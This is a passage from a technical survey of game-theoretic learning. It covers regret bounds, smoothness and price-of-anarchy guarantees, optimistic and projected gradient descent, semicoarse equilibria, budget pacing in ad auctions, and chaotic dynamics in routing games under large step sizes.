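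Because costs are not negative, a bound on the average cost limits how often bad rounds occur. If the average is at most 2.5 times the optimum, no more than a quarter of the rounds can have a cost over ten times the optimum. A stronger result holds in non-atomic routing games, where Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) showed that when drivers have low regret, traffic on most days is close to equilibrium.

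It also matters that the cost is a sum. Suppose 100 agents share 100 identical links, and each link's delay is its load. Every day, ten agents chosen at random all use one random link, and the other 90 each get a link to themselves. Each agent has a delay of 10 one day in ten and a delay of 1 otherwise, an average of 1.9. If it always used the same link, it would share it with 0.99 other agents on average, and its average delay would be higher, at 1.99, so it has no regret.

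The total delay is 190 against an optimum of 100, well within the factor of 5/2. But the busiest link carries ten agents every day, when no link needs to carry more than one. Blum and colleagues proved that if social cost means the load on the busiest of n links, the price of total anarchy grows at least in proportion to √n, exponentially faster than the price of anarchy. With two links both are 3/2, but with many links the guarantee for this measure of cost is weaker without convergence.

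### Faster rates from optimistic updates

The √T regret bound allows for opponents that change their behaviour as awkwardly as possible. Other gradient learners with small steps change gradually, so the last gradient is a good forecast of the next one. Optimistic gradient descent uses this forecast. Without projection, its update is

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − 2ηg(t) + ηg(t−1)

The agent counts the newest gradient twice and takes back the extra step it made on the previous forecast.

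Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, showed that a family of optimistic rules has regret of at most

α + β × (sum of squared changes in the agent's gradient) − γ × (sum of squared changes in its strategy)

for positive constants α, β and γ. An agent's gradient changes only when other agents move, and their movement lowers the bounds on their own regrets. With a small enough step size, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones when all the bounds are added together. The total regret R then stays below a constant however long the agents play, so the average cost approaches the smoothness bound at a rate of 1/T instead of 1/√T.

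In the three-agent congestion game, an optimistic variant of multiplicative weights keeps R below about 33, whereas the bound for plain gradient descent after 10,000 rounds was 1,200. The guarantee on average cost improves only from 15.18 to 15.005. Faster learning shrinks the regret term, but nearly all of the guarantee comes from the ratio λ/(1 − μ) = 5/2, which stays the same.

One agent's negative regret can offset another's positive regret, so the total can be small even when some agents' regret is large. Syrgkanis and colleagues bound individual regret separately, at order T^(1/4). Their analysis assumes that each agent learns the expected loss of every available action, and that all agents use rules of this kind. They also describe a modification that keeps an agent's regret near √T if the other agents do not use such rules. A follow-up, *Learning in Games* (2016), also proves fast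 convergence to approximate optimality in smooth games. Piliouras and colleagues cite a 2022 result with regret of order log T.

### When a good cost bound implies convergence

If λ/(1 − μ) is close to 1, the bound on costs also says something about where the agents end up. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, proved that optimistic gradient descent then approaches a Nash equilibrium. Suppose λ = 1 − μ exactly. Smoothness gives

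Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≤ (1 − μ) C(x*) + μ C(x) ≤ C(x)

So in every round the agents' total loss is at least the sum of the losses each would have had by switching alone to its part of x*, which means the total regret can't be negative. But the optimistic bound caps the total regret at a constant minus a multiple of the total squared movement. The squared movement over the whole run is therefore bounded, so the agents hardly move in most rounds. An agent following its gradient hardly moves only when it has almost nothing to gain by moving, so in those rounds the agents are close to equilibrium.

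Two-agent constant-sum games, where the losses always add up to the same number, satisfy this condition. One example is f₁ = xy and f₂ = −xy, where plain gradient descent spirals outwards at every step size. With a step size of η = 0.1, 1,000 plain steps multiply the distance from the equilibrium by about 145, while 1,000 optimistic steps reduce it to about 0.6% of its starting value.

In constant-sum games with any number of agents, the condition λ = 1 − μ is equivalent to a slightly weaker form of the previous section's variational stability, with "at least zero" in place of "above zero". A price of anarchy of 1 doesn't guarantee that optimistic gradient descent converges. Every equilibrium of a constant-sum game is trivially optimal, yet Anagnostides and Sandholm give a three-agent game with a price of anarchy of 1 where the method fails to converge.

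They were mainly interested in games with many agents, where the smoothness bound sometimes approaches 1 as the population grows. The result for these games is usually weaker, since almost all agents are nearly best-responding but a vanishing fraction may still have a lot to gain by switching. The ratio also doesn't always approach 1 in large populations. It is still 4/3 in Pigou's network, where each car is negligible, so convergence can't be shown this way for road traffic in general.

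### Dominated strategies and chaos

Piliouras and colleagues object that low regret does not rule out behaviour no sensible agent would choose. They prove that agents in a smooth game can all have low regret while playing strictly dominated strategies in every round. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy is better whatever the other agents do.

Their example adds an optional toll to the two-link game. Each agent chooses a link and may also pay the toll, which adds, say, 0.4 to its loss and brings no benefit. The agents swap links every round, never collide, and always pay the toll. Each loses 1.4 per round, but would lose only 1 without the toll. Regret, however, compares an agent only with fixed strategies, and staying on one link without the toll would have given an average loss of 1.5 per round. The agents therefore have negative regret, and their average regret approaches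 its limit at the fast 1/T rate.

The cost bound still holds in this example. The total loss is 2.8, or 1.4 times the optimum of 2, which is lower than the expected total of 3 at the Nash equilibrium where the agents toss coins and skip the toll. The objection is right that low regret is poor evidence of sensible behaviour, but the bound concerns only total cost.

The learning algorithms are also built to produce this outcome. Each agent stores a schedule of actions and the losses it should observe while everyone follows their schedules. If the observed losses differ, it switches permanently to an ordinary low-regret algorithm. This design gives it low regret against any opponents, but it learns nothing when it plays with its intended partners. Gradient learners have no schedule. The toll game is a potential game, so with small enough steps they would typically end at a Nash equilibrium,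 where nobody pays the toll.

Low swap regret, a stricter requirement, also rules out the toll. Swap regret is the most an agent could have saved by replacing each action, every time it played it, with another of its choice. Replacing "first link with toll" with "first link", and likewise for the second, would have saved 0.4 per round. If every agent has low swap regret, the history of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating even after it learns which action it is about to play.

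Low swap regret can also guarantee things other than low total cost, such as auction revenue, though perhaps only after a very long time. In *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) proved that when bids between 0 and 1 must be multiples of 1/k, average revenue comes within about 1/k + ε of the second-highest bidder's value after at most roughly k⁵/ε² rounds. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10¹² rounds, or about 32 years at one auction per millisecond. Bidders in their experiments converged faster than this.

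Learning can fail to settle even when agents have low swap regret. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six agents, each with two actions, in which the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is chaotic. Each agent's swap regret per round still falls like 1/T, and its average strategy converges to its part of a Nash equilibrium. The chaos requires two groups of three agents to start as exact mirror images. In their simulations, a tiny asymmetry led the agents into one of several cycles instead. The smoothness argument applies to chaotic play and cycles as well as to play that settles, so the quality of the guarantee depends on the game's λ and μ.

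### Budget pacing: a guarantee that needs more than low regret

Online advertising has many learners that may never converge. Advertisers give a platform a budget, and automated agents bid for them in thousands of auctions a day, scaling down their bids so that the money lasts. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, analysed a gradient rule for doing this. If an ad slot is worth v to the advertiser, the agent bids v/(1 + m), where m is a multiplier that starts at 0. After each auction it updates

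m ← m − η(ρ − z)

where z is what it just paid and ρ is its budget divided by the number of rounds. Projection keeps m between zero and an upper limit. Suppose ρ = 1, v = 4, m = 1 and η = 0.1. The agent bids 2. If it wins and pays 2, m rises to 1.1 and its next bid for a similar slot is 1.90. If it loses and pays nothing, m falls to 0.9 and the next bid is 2.11.

The measure of success is liquid welfare, which caps each advertiser's contribution at what it could pay. An advertiser with a budget of $100 that wins slots worth $300 to it contributes $100. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that if all agents use the rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half of what any allocation could achieve, minus an error that grows slightly faster than √T. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions, among others, and the advertisers' values may be correlated. The factor of one half matches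 the best possible guarantee for agents at a pure Nash equilibrium in a truthful auction, but the result does not require the multipliers to converge.

Roughly, the argument considers two cases. When m rises from zero and later returns to it, the agent's payments over that stretch average ρ. Since the agent never bids above its value, it received at least ρ per round in value, which is the most its budget lets it contribute to liquid welfare on average. When m is zero, the agent bids its full value, so if it loses a slot that the best allocation would have given it, someone else paid at least that value. The optimal liquid welfare is therefore at most the liquid welfare the agents achieve plus their payments, which never exceed the liquid welfare they achieve.

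This argument depends on how the rule adjusts its bids. Gaitonde and colleagues show that low individual regret alone does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal liquid welfare when bidders have budgets. In their simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing, agents that used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, had lower regret than agents using the pacing rule but achieved less liquid welfare.

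## Guarantees that hold for gradient descent in particular

Low regret allows some odd behaviour, such as paying a useless toll in every round. Gradient descent achieves low regret by taking short steps downhill, and this rules out some of the outcomes that low regret permits. It can also bound the cost in games where low regret alone guarantees nothing.

### Regret without convexity

The regret proof in the previous section uses convexity only to compare the inner products ⟨gᵢ(t), xᵢ(t) − z⟩ with the losses that agent i would have saved by playing z. Here gᵢ(t) is agent i's own gradient in round t, and z is any fixed strategy. Without that comparison, the same proof still bounds the sum of the inner products:

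Lᵢ(T) = Σₜ ⟨gᵢ(t), xᵢ(t) − z⟩ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

This sum is the agent's linearised regret, Lᵢ(T). With η = D/(G√T), it is at most DG√T, whether or not the loss is convex. If the agent had moved a small fraction δ of the way towards z in every round, its total loss would have been lower by about δLᵢ(T). Ordinary regret measures how much lower the total loss would have been if the agent had played z in every round.

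When the loss is convex, a complete switch saves at most Lᵢ(T), so low linearised regret implies low regret. The reverse is false. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, with losses

f₁ = x²/2 − 0.6xy + y² and f₂ = y²/2 − 0.6xy + x²

The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), which is also the social optimum, with a total loss of 0. If the agents instead play (1, 1) in odd rounds and (−1, −1) in even rounds, each loses 0.9 per round. If agent 1 had played a fixed number z, the xy term would have averaged to zero, and its average loss would have been z²/2 + 1, which is at least 1. Neither agent has regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the total loss is 1.8 in every round.

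Gradient learners can't sustain this, because in every round each agent would have gained by moving slightly towards 0, and its linearised regret against 0 grows by 0.4 per round.

### Local smoothness

Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, introduced a version of smoothness that fits this kind of regret. It replaces agent i's loss after a complete switch to xᵢ* with a straight-line estimate based on its gradient at x. A game is locally (λ, μ)-smooth if, for a social optimum x* and every x,

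Σᵢ [fᵢ(x) + ⟨∇ᵢfᵢ(x), xᵢ* − xᵢ⟩] ≤ λ C(x*) + μ C(x)

Let L be the sum of the agents' linearised regrets against x*, and let μ be below 1. The cost bound for gradient learners then follows much as it did for low regret. By the definition of L, the total cost over T rounds is

Σₜ C(x(t)) = Σₜ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x(t)) + ⟨gᵢ(t), xᵢ* − xᵢ(t)⟩] + L

Local smoothness in each round bounds the right side by λT C(x*) + μ Σₜ C(x(t)) + L.

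Rearranging gives

average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(x*) + L/((1 − μ)T)

In the example above, the left side of the local condition is (x² + y²)/2, while the social cost is at least 0.9(x² + y²). The condition therefore holds with μ = 5/9, and since the optimal cost is 0, the average cost is at most 2.25L/T. With D = 2 and G = 1.6, this bound is 0.144 after 10,000 rounds. Ordinary smoothness would need μ = 10/9, which gives no bound.

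Roughgarden and Schoppmann's guarantee covers Nash equilibria and all correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent that knows which strategy it is about to play cannot gain by changing it, even slightly towards xᵢ*. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out only gains from switching to a strategy chosen beforehand. This isn't enough for the guarantee, since the alternating agents' total loss stays at 1.8 when the local bound is 0. Gradient learners may not reach a correlated equilibrium, but the bound can still apply to them because it requires only that they not gain by moving towards x*.

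Roughgarden and Schoppmann used the condition to work out the worst-case price of anarchy in splittable congestion games, where each agent can divide its traffic among several routes, as a delivery company does with its vans. Suppose a road has delay as + b when its total traffic is s, and agent i contributes xᵢ of that traffic. The road's share of the left side is

s*(as + b) + a Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ* − xᵢ)

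where stars mark the amounts at the optimum. Each product xᵢ(xᵢ* − xᵢ) is at most (xᵢ*)²/4, so their sum is at most (s*)²/4. The terms containing a then satisfy

s*s + (s*)²/4 ≤ (s*)² + s²/3

because the right side exceeds the left by (3s* − 2s)²/12. The game is therefore locally (1, 1/3)-smooth, and the bound is 3/2. The same calculation with complete switches gives only about 2.62. A later framework, pathwise smoothness, contains both conditions as special cases, as Raimondo (2020) showed in *Pathwise smooth splittable congestion games and inefficiency*.

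The derivation for gradient learners works for non-convex losses, but local smoothness is then harder to satisfy. It requires the social cost to be at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum at every point where each agent's own gradient is zero. If agents can get stuck in local minima whose social cost is 100 times the optimum, no choice of λ and μ gives a bound below 100.

### Other quantities that settle along the path

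The squared distance to z is not the only quantity whose changes add up in this way. Take any smooth function h(x) of the joint strategy. Under continuous-time gradient descent away from the edges of the strategy sets, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢh(x), ∇ᵢfᵢ(x)⟩

The average rate of change of h over a run of length T is (h(x(T)) − h(x(0)))/T. If the strategies stay in a bounded region, h stays bounded too, so this average tends to zero as T grows, even if the strategies cycle forever.

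Finite steps add an error. For some constant K,

h(x(t+1)) − h(x(t)) = −η(t) Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢh, ∇ᵢfᵢ⟩ + an error of at most K η(t)²

When we add these equations, every value of h except the first and last cancels on the left. Dividing by the sum of the step sizes shows that the average of Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢh, ∇ᵢfᵢ⟩, with each round weighted by its step size, is at most

(|h(x(T)) − h(x(0))| + K Σₜ η(t)²) / Σₜ η(t)

in absolute value. If η(t) = c/√t, the denominator grows like 2c√T and the sum of squares only like c² ln T, so the average tends to zero.

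Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, defined an equilibrium by this property. In a first-order coarse correlated equilibrium, every function h in a chosen family has an average rate of change of zero. A second version treats the edges of the strategy sets differently and requires only an inequality. Ahunbay proved that gradient descent approaches both versions, simultaneously for all smooth h with Lipschitz gradients, when the strategy sets are boxes, probability simplices or sets with smoothly curved boundaries. The case of general polyhedra is open.

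In games with non-convex losses, agents can approximate a first-order coarse correlated equilibrium by running gradient descent, whereas even approximating a point where no agent can gain to first order is computationally hard.

Setting h = ‖xᵢ − z‖²/2 recovers linearised regret, since its rate of change is −⟨gᵢ, xᵢ − z⟩. In games with finitely many actions, these functions alone define the ordinary coarse correlated equilibria when z ranges over the agent's actions. Every other h adds a condition that gradient learners satisfy but other low-regret learners might not.

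### Cost bounds as Lyapunov functions

These functions can also prove cost bounds. Write ḣ(x) for the rate at which h changes as the learners pass through x, and suppose that for some constant γ,

C(x) + ḣ(x) ≤ γ at every joint strategy x

In continuous time, the average cost up to time T is then at most γ + (h(x(0)) − h(x(T)))/T, which tends to γ as T grows because h is bounded. The cost can exceed γ only while h is falling. In discrete time, the bound also has an error term, which vanishes under suitable step sizes.

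The bowl-shaped prisoner's dilemma from the second section gives an example with one variable. Take c = 1 and let both agents start at the same number x, so that dx/dt = −2x. The social cost is 4x² − 4x + 2, which has its minimum of 1 at x = 1/2 and equals 2 at the equilibrium, x = 0. Choose h = 2(x − 1/2)². Then ḣ = 4x − 8x², and

C + ḣ = 2 − 4x² ≤ 2

The long-run average cost is therefore at most 2, or twice the optimum, which is exactly the price of anarchy of this game.

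An ordinary Lyapunov function falls along every path until the learners reach equilibrium. This h falls while x is above 1/2 but rises as x continues towards 0, which is why Ahunbay calls such functions generalised Lyapunov functions. The rise is harmless because the cost is below 2 on that part of the path.

Smoothness proofs have the same form. Rearranging the local smoothness condition gives

C(x) − Σᵢ ⟨∇ᵢfᵢ(x), xᵢ − xᵢ*⟩/(1 − μ) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(x*)

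The second term on the left is ḣ for h = ‖x − x*‖²/(2(1 − μ)). In games with finitely many actions, an agent's expected loss is linear in its own probabilities, so the straight-line estimate is exact and local smoothness is the same as Roughgarden's original condition. A smoothness proof therefore amounts to searching for a generalised Lyapunov function only among multiples of the squared distance to the optimum.

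For first-order equilibria in general, finding the best γ and h is the dual of a linear programme that maximises expected cost over equilibria. Any h that satisfies the inequality proves a valid bound. Whether the bound from the best h always matches the worst equilibrium depends on technical conditions that Ahunbay does not settle in general.

Allowing more functions can improve the bound, but finding a good function is hard. Ahunbay works through the game f₁ = xy and f₂ = −xy on the square from −1 to 1, where gradient learners circle the centre and the edges push them inward if they start too far out. Proving that the long-run average of x² + y² is at most 1 takes a function defined in several pieces and a case-by-case check.

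### What the step sizes must satisfy

The strongest form of Ahunbay's result requires all agents to use the same step sizes. These must not increase, their sum must be infinite, and the sum of their squares must become negligible compared with their sum. A constant step size η leaves a permanent error proportional to η. Steps that shrink like 1/t² have a finite sum, so the learners may stop before they get near an equilibrium.

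The circling game shows why the agents' steps must match. Under equal small steps, h = xy changes at the rate x² − y², so the long-run averages of x² and y² are equal. If agent 1's steps are always twice as large, the circle becomes an ellipse and the average of x² is twice that of y². A fixed ratio only alters the weights in the condition, but if the ratio changes during learning, no fixed weights work.

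When agents use different step sizes, the guarantee remains only for functions that depend on the strategies of agents with the same step sizes, but it holds even if the other agents behave adversarially. This includes any function of a single agent's strategy, so each agent keeps its low linearised regret. The squared distance to the optimum is a sum of such functions, one for each agent. Smoothness bounds therefore still hold with different step sizes as long as all the agents are gradient learners, but a bound that relies on a function like xy may not.

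### Semicoarse equilibria and price competition

Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, worked out which of these conditions one can state as linear inequalities on the actions that agents play. They use quadratic functions of one agent's probabilities, so agents may have different step sizes. In a semicoarse equilibrium, an agent can't gain by either of two kinds of replacement:

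- Choose a set of actions. Whenever the agent would play one of them, it plays a random action from outside the set instead.
- Arrange some actions in a cycle. Whenever the agent would play one of them, it plays one of that action's two neighbours, each with probability 1/2. In a cycle of two, the actions simply trade places.

Suppose one agent sets a coin to heads or tails, and another either guesses the side or passes. The guesser's loss is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong guess or a pass. If it guesses correctly in three rounds out of four and passes in the fourth, its average loss is 0.25. Always guessing heads would have given an average loss of 0.5, so the agent has no regret. But replacing each pass with a random guess would have reduced the expected loss in that round by 0.5, so no semicoarse equilibrium includes passing. Gradient descent also eliminates passing.

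Every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse, because in a correlated equilibrium no agent can gain from any way of replacing one action with another, including all of the replacements above. Ahunbay and Bichler describe semicoarse equilibria as a subset of the correlated equilibria, but their definitions imply the reverse. They also prove that the list of replacements can't be extended in general. If at least two agents have more than two actions, then for any other linear replacement rule there is a game in which gradient learners cycle and an agent would have gained by using that rule.

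Their main application is Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices from a grid and the cheapest firm serves the whole market, with ties split equally. They prove that every outcome with positive probability in a semicoarse equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if either of these conditions holds:

- At least two firms share the lowest marginal cost, and the profit from serving the whole market is a strictly concave function of price.
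- At least three firms share the lowest marginal cost, and that profit is weakly concave.

At least two of the lowest-cost firms then charge either their marginal cost or one grid step more. Low regret alone doesn't guarantee this, because when demand doesn't depend on price, the game is equivalent to a first-price auction, which has coarse correlated equilibria far from its Nash equilibria.

With exactly two lowest-cost firms and only weak concavity, the result depends on how the prices are spaced. Semicoarse equilibria are sensitive to such details because gradient descent is too. For example, if an agent has two actions and we add an exact copy of the better one, the total probability of choosing the better action or its copy rises a third faster than the better action's probability did before.

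Convergence to Nash equilibrium is bad for the firms. Suppose two firms have a marginal cost of 20 cents, prices are whole cents, and demand is 1 − p at a price of p dollars. Their total profit is highest at a price of 60 cents, where it is 0.16. At the equilibrium prices of 21 and 20 cents, it is 0.0079 (about 5% of the maximum) and zero. If welfare means the learners' total payoff, as it does elsewhere in this subject, gradient learning eliminates nearly all of it.

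Buyers gain from the lower price. Their surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, rises from 0.08 at 60 cents to about 0.31 at 21 cents. Profit and surplus together rise from 0.24 to 0.32. A method that brought these learners closer to their own social optimum would teach them to collude.

### Dominated strategies survive the refinement

Piliouras and colleagues proved in 2026 that refinements of this kind still admit strictly dominated strategies. In the toll game from the previous section, if the agents swap links every round and always pay the useless toll of 0.4, the outcome is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a semicoarse one, because each agent would gain by exchanging a tolled action with its toll-free version.

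Now suppose each agent pays the toll on every second visit to each link. Swapping the two actions would add a toll as often as it removed one, so the agent would gain nothing. Replacing both toll actions with a random free link would cost 1.5 on average instead of 1.4. No other replacement on the list helps either, so the outcome is a semicoarse equilibrium in which each agent pays a needless toll in half the rounds.

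A gradient learner can behave in a similar way, so this is not just a weakness of the definition. Suppose one agent learns with η = 0.1 while the other follows a script, moving to the learner's link every 25 rounds. Staying then costs the learner 2, moving costs 1, and moving and paying the toll costs 1.4. Even the tolled move is better than staying, so gradient descent raises the probability of that move too. The probability climbs to 0.12 and then falls back to zero, just as the other agent switches again. The learner pays the toll in about 6% of rounds forever. No guarantee that holds for gradient descent against every opponent could rule out this behavior.

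The refinement still limits such behaviour. If one action beats another by a fixed margin, an agent in a semicoarse equilibrium plays the worse action no more often than the better one. The Bertrand result also holds, because it covers every semicoarse equilibrium of that game. The cost bounds hold too, because they already include any tolls that agents waste.

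## When step sizes are too large for the bounds to apply

The guarantees for gradient learners all depend on small enough steps. Learners whose steps are too large can do worse than every equilibrium of their game, and even a tight price-of-anarchy bound doesn't cover them.

### Two identical roads

Suppose N units of traffic choose between two roads every day, and the delay on each road equals its load. Each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, and all drivers use the first road with the same probability x, so the delays are Nx and N(1 − x). The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

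Every driver now learns by projected gradient descent with step size η. The raw step lowers the probability of each road by η times its delay, and projection adds the same amount back to both. Together they give

x ← x − ηN(x − 1/2)

so each day multiplies the deviation from an even split by 1 − ηN. If ηN is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot the even split every day, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

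With η = 0.001 and N = 1,500, the imbalance between the two roads is multiplied by −0.5 each day, so a 51–49 split evens out within days. With N = 2,500 the factor is −1.5, and the same split grows until all the traffic is on one road after ten days. The next day it is all on the other road, and it keeps switching every day. Every driver then has a delay of N instead of N/2, so the total delay is twice the optimum.

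Each driver is right to move towards the road that was quicker yesterday, but they all move at once and by too much. Continuous-time gradient descent can't overshoot, so it converges here for every N. More generally, a continuous-time model can be a misleading guide to discrete learning. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) show in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* that three discrete learning rules with the same continuous-time limit can behave in drastically different ways, even in symmetric games with two actions.

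### From a steady split to chaos

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same instability for multiplicative weights, a relative of gradient descent that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that is smaller for worse actions. Here the factor is (1 − ε) raised to the power of the road's delay, where ε is the learning rate, and the driver then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1.

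Let the delays be αNx and βN(1 − x). At equilibrium a share b = β/(α + β) of the traffic uses the first road. This is again the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1 for every α and β. The update is

x ← x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))), with a = (α + β)N ln(1/(1 − ε))

For small ε, a is roughly ε times the sum of the delays the two roads would have if each carried all the traffic, so extra traffic has the same effect as faster learning.

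The update multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by e^(−a(x − b)). If x is a small distance d above b, the logarithm of the odds falls by ad, which lowers x by about ab(1 − b)d. Each day thus multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b), and the equilibrium is stable only if

a < 2/(b(1 − b))

The threshold for a is 8 for two identical roads and about 9.5 when b = 0.7. At a = 8, a 60–40 split one day leads to roughly a 40–60 split the next.

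The table shows where the traffic ends up for b = 0.7 when 20% of drivers start on the first road.

| a | Share on the first road, day after day | Average share | Average cost ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 49.9%, 90.1%, then repeat | 70% | 1.19 |
| 13.3 | 51.6%, 92.5%, 38.2%, 97.7%, then repeat | 70% | 1.31 |
| 20 | 100.0%, 97.1%, 12.9%, then repeat | 70% | 1.78 |

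At a = 6 the split settles within a few days, going from 20% to 83%, 69% and then 70%. Once a passes 9.5, the split follows a two-day cycle instead of settling, and at about 12.9 the cycle lengthens to four days. The cycle length keeps doubling as a grows, with each doubling taking a smaller increase in a than the last. This is called period doubling, and it is a common route to chaos in systems unrelated to traffic.

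The three-day cycle at a = 20 implies chaos. If a continuous rule on an interval has a cycle of length three, it has cycles of every length and is Li–Yorke chaotic. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and repeatedly separate by a distance that doesn't shrink to zero. Chotibut and colleagues proved that a three-day cycle appears for every b other than 1/2 once a is large enough. With two identical roads, cycles never last longer than two days, but with three or more roads chaos eventually appears even if they are all identical.

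A typical run can look regular even when the system is chaotic in this sense. The special starting points can be so rare that a random start almost never hits one, and the run at a = 20 settles into a regular cycle. For other values of a, simulated runs wander without repeating. Two stable cycles can also exist at once, and the long-run cost then depends on where the drivers started.

### Why the average flow looks right and the average cost does not

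The average share is 70% in every row of the table, exactly the equilibrium share. Each day's update subtracts a(x − b) from the logarithm of the odds, so after T days the total change is −a times the sum of the deviations from b. The odds can't approach zero or infinity, because drivers return to a nearly empty road when they find it is quick. The sum of the deviations therefore stays bounded, so the average deviation tends to zero as T grows.

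The costs don't average out in the same way. If we scale the delays so that α + β = 1, the social cost is

C(x) = N²(b(1 − b) + (x − b)²)

A swing in either direction adds to it. Averaging over time gives

average cost ÷ optimum = 1 + (variance of x)/(b(1 − b))

With two roads and delays proportional to load, the long-run ratio never exceeds 2, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean b has a variance of at most b(1 − b). For two identical roads, the ratio approaches that limit quickly, reaching about 1.5 at a = 10 and 1.97 at a = 20.

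The swinging drivers would appear to be at equilibrium to anyone who recorded only average flows, or only the average delay on each road. Piliouras and colleagues make this objection to gradient equilibrium, a recent solution concept that the drivers satisfy because it requires only that an agent's gradients average to zero over time.

### Steeper delays

When delays rise more steeply than the load, the limit of 2 no longer holds. Piliouras and colleagues studied two identical roads whose delay is the load raised to the power p. If all the traffic uses one road, each driver's delay is Nᵖ instead of (N/2)ᵖ, which is 2ᵖ times as long. They proved that when a exceeds a threshold, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle, and that as a grows, the total delay in this cycle approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times for p = 4. The worst equilibrium of any network with delays of that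 degree has a total delay only about 2.15 times the optimum, and in this game the equilibrium is optimal.

Their a is half the a used here, which is 2Nᵖ ln(1/(1 − ε)) for these roads. On the scale used here, their threshold is 2ᵖ⁺²/p, which is 8 for p = 1, as before, and 16 for p = 4.

Below the threshold, the equilibrium is stable against small deviations, but for p = 4 this protects it only weakly. The equation that Piliouras and colleagues derive for the two-day cycle already has solutions from a ≈ 13.3 upward. At a = 14, drivers settle at an even split if 30% of them start on the first road. If 20% start there, the share on that road ends up alternating between 6% and 94%, at about 11.5 times the optimal cost. So the loss doesn't grow gradually from 1 as it does with linear delays, and a large disruption on a single day could permanently move a population away from an equilibrium it had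 held for years.

Multiplicative weights never lets a probability reach zero, but chaos can occur without this feature. Piliouras and colleagues show this with an example that uses projected gradient descent. One unit of traffic splits between two roads. The second road's delay is always 2/3. The first road's delay is 2x/3 while its share of traffic x is at most 0.7, and beyond that it rises with a slope of 5. Each day x falls by the first road's delay minus the second's (η = 2 in the convention of the first example). Starting from 0.1, the share goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then back to 0.1, which is a three-day cycle, so the rule is chaotic. Projection never changes x in this cycle because x never reaches 0 or 1.

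The average cost over this cycle is 0.84, compared with 0.67 at equilibrium, where x = 0.74, and 0.5 at the optimum. The equilibrium is therefore 4/3 times as costly as the optimum, and the cycle is 1.68 times as costly.

### What happens to the regret guarantee

These results are consistent with the theorem that low-regret learners stay within the smoothness bound, because these learners don't have low regret. In the first example, staying on one road would have halved a driver's average delay, so each driver's regret keeps growing by N/2 a day. For multiplicative weights with linear delays, Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run regret per day equals N times the variance of x (again with α + β = 1), so regret and excess delay appear at the same threshold.

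With a fixed step size η, the regret bound for gradient descent never falls below ηG²/2 per day, where G is the largest possible gradient, here N. Once ηN exceeds 2, the bound is more than N per day. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't rule out any outcome, because no driver's delay ever exceeds N.

Shrinking the steps over time eventually restores the guarantee. If the step on day t is 1/√t, the two-road system stays unstable until N/√t falls below 2, which takes N²/4 days. For N = 1,000, that is 250,000 days, or nearly 700 years. With delays of degree p, the wait grows like N²ᵖ. Chotibut and colleagues add that if traffic grows in proportion to √t, the instability never ends.

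These waits depend on an arbitrary choice of units, though. If we measure delays in hours instead of minutes but keep the step at 1/√t, the wait becomes 3,600 times shorter. Dividing the step by G, as in the regret theorem, removes this dependence on units, and with that step the two-road system is stable from the first day.

The trouble with dividing by G is that it can make learning very slow. With m identical roads and delays of degree p, the worst possible delay is mᵖ times the equilibrium delay. To bring the bound on regret per day down to a tenth of the equilibrium delay, the theorem needs 200m²ᵖ days:

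| Roads | Degree p | Days until the guarantee is useful | Time for learners to halve a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 800 | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 4 | 51,200 | 7 months |
| 10 | 4 | 20 billion | 47,000 years |

The last column uses the step size that the theorem prescribes for a run of that length. In the first two rows, the learners are close to equilibrium long before the theorem guarantees anything useful, so the wait is mostly due to a weakness in the proof. In the last row, though, the prescribed step is too small to be useful.

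Chotibut and colleagues also object to the common practice of rescaling costs to between 0 and 1. Rescaling makes the regret term look small, but one unit is then the delay in the worst traffic jam the network could produce, which would be very long in a city the size of New York.

### Whose step sizes are realistic?

Chotibut and colleagues argue that a step that keeps shrinking is a poor model of behaviour, since an agent with a tiny step has more or less stopped learning. They prefer a fixed learning rate and stress that any fixed rate, even 2⁻¹⁰⁰, becomes unstable with enough traffic. At that rate, however, two roads whose delays equal their loads would need about 5 × 10³⁰ units of traffic to become unstable. The result therefore matters mainly for learners that respond strongly to one day's delays.

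Piliouras and colleagues make a better argument, that agents lack the information to choose the step that converges fastest. In their two-road game, that step depends on the total traffic and the degree of the delay function, and selfish agents that react to their own delays know neither. They call relying on this step "global finetuning". But drivers only need a step that isn't too large, and a cautious guess only slows convergence.

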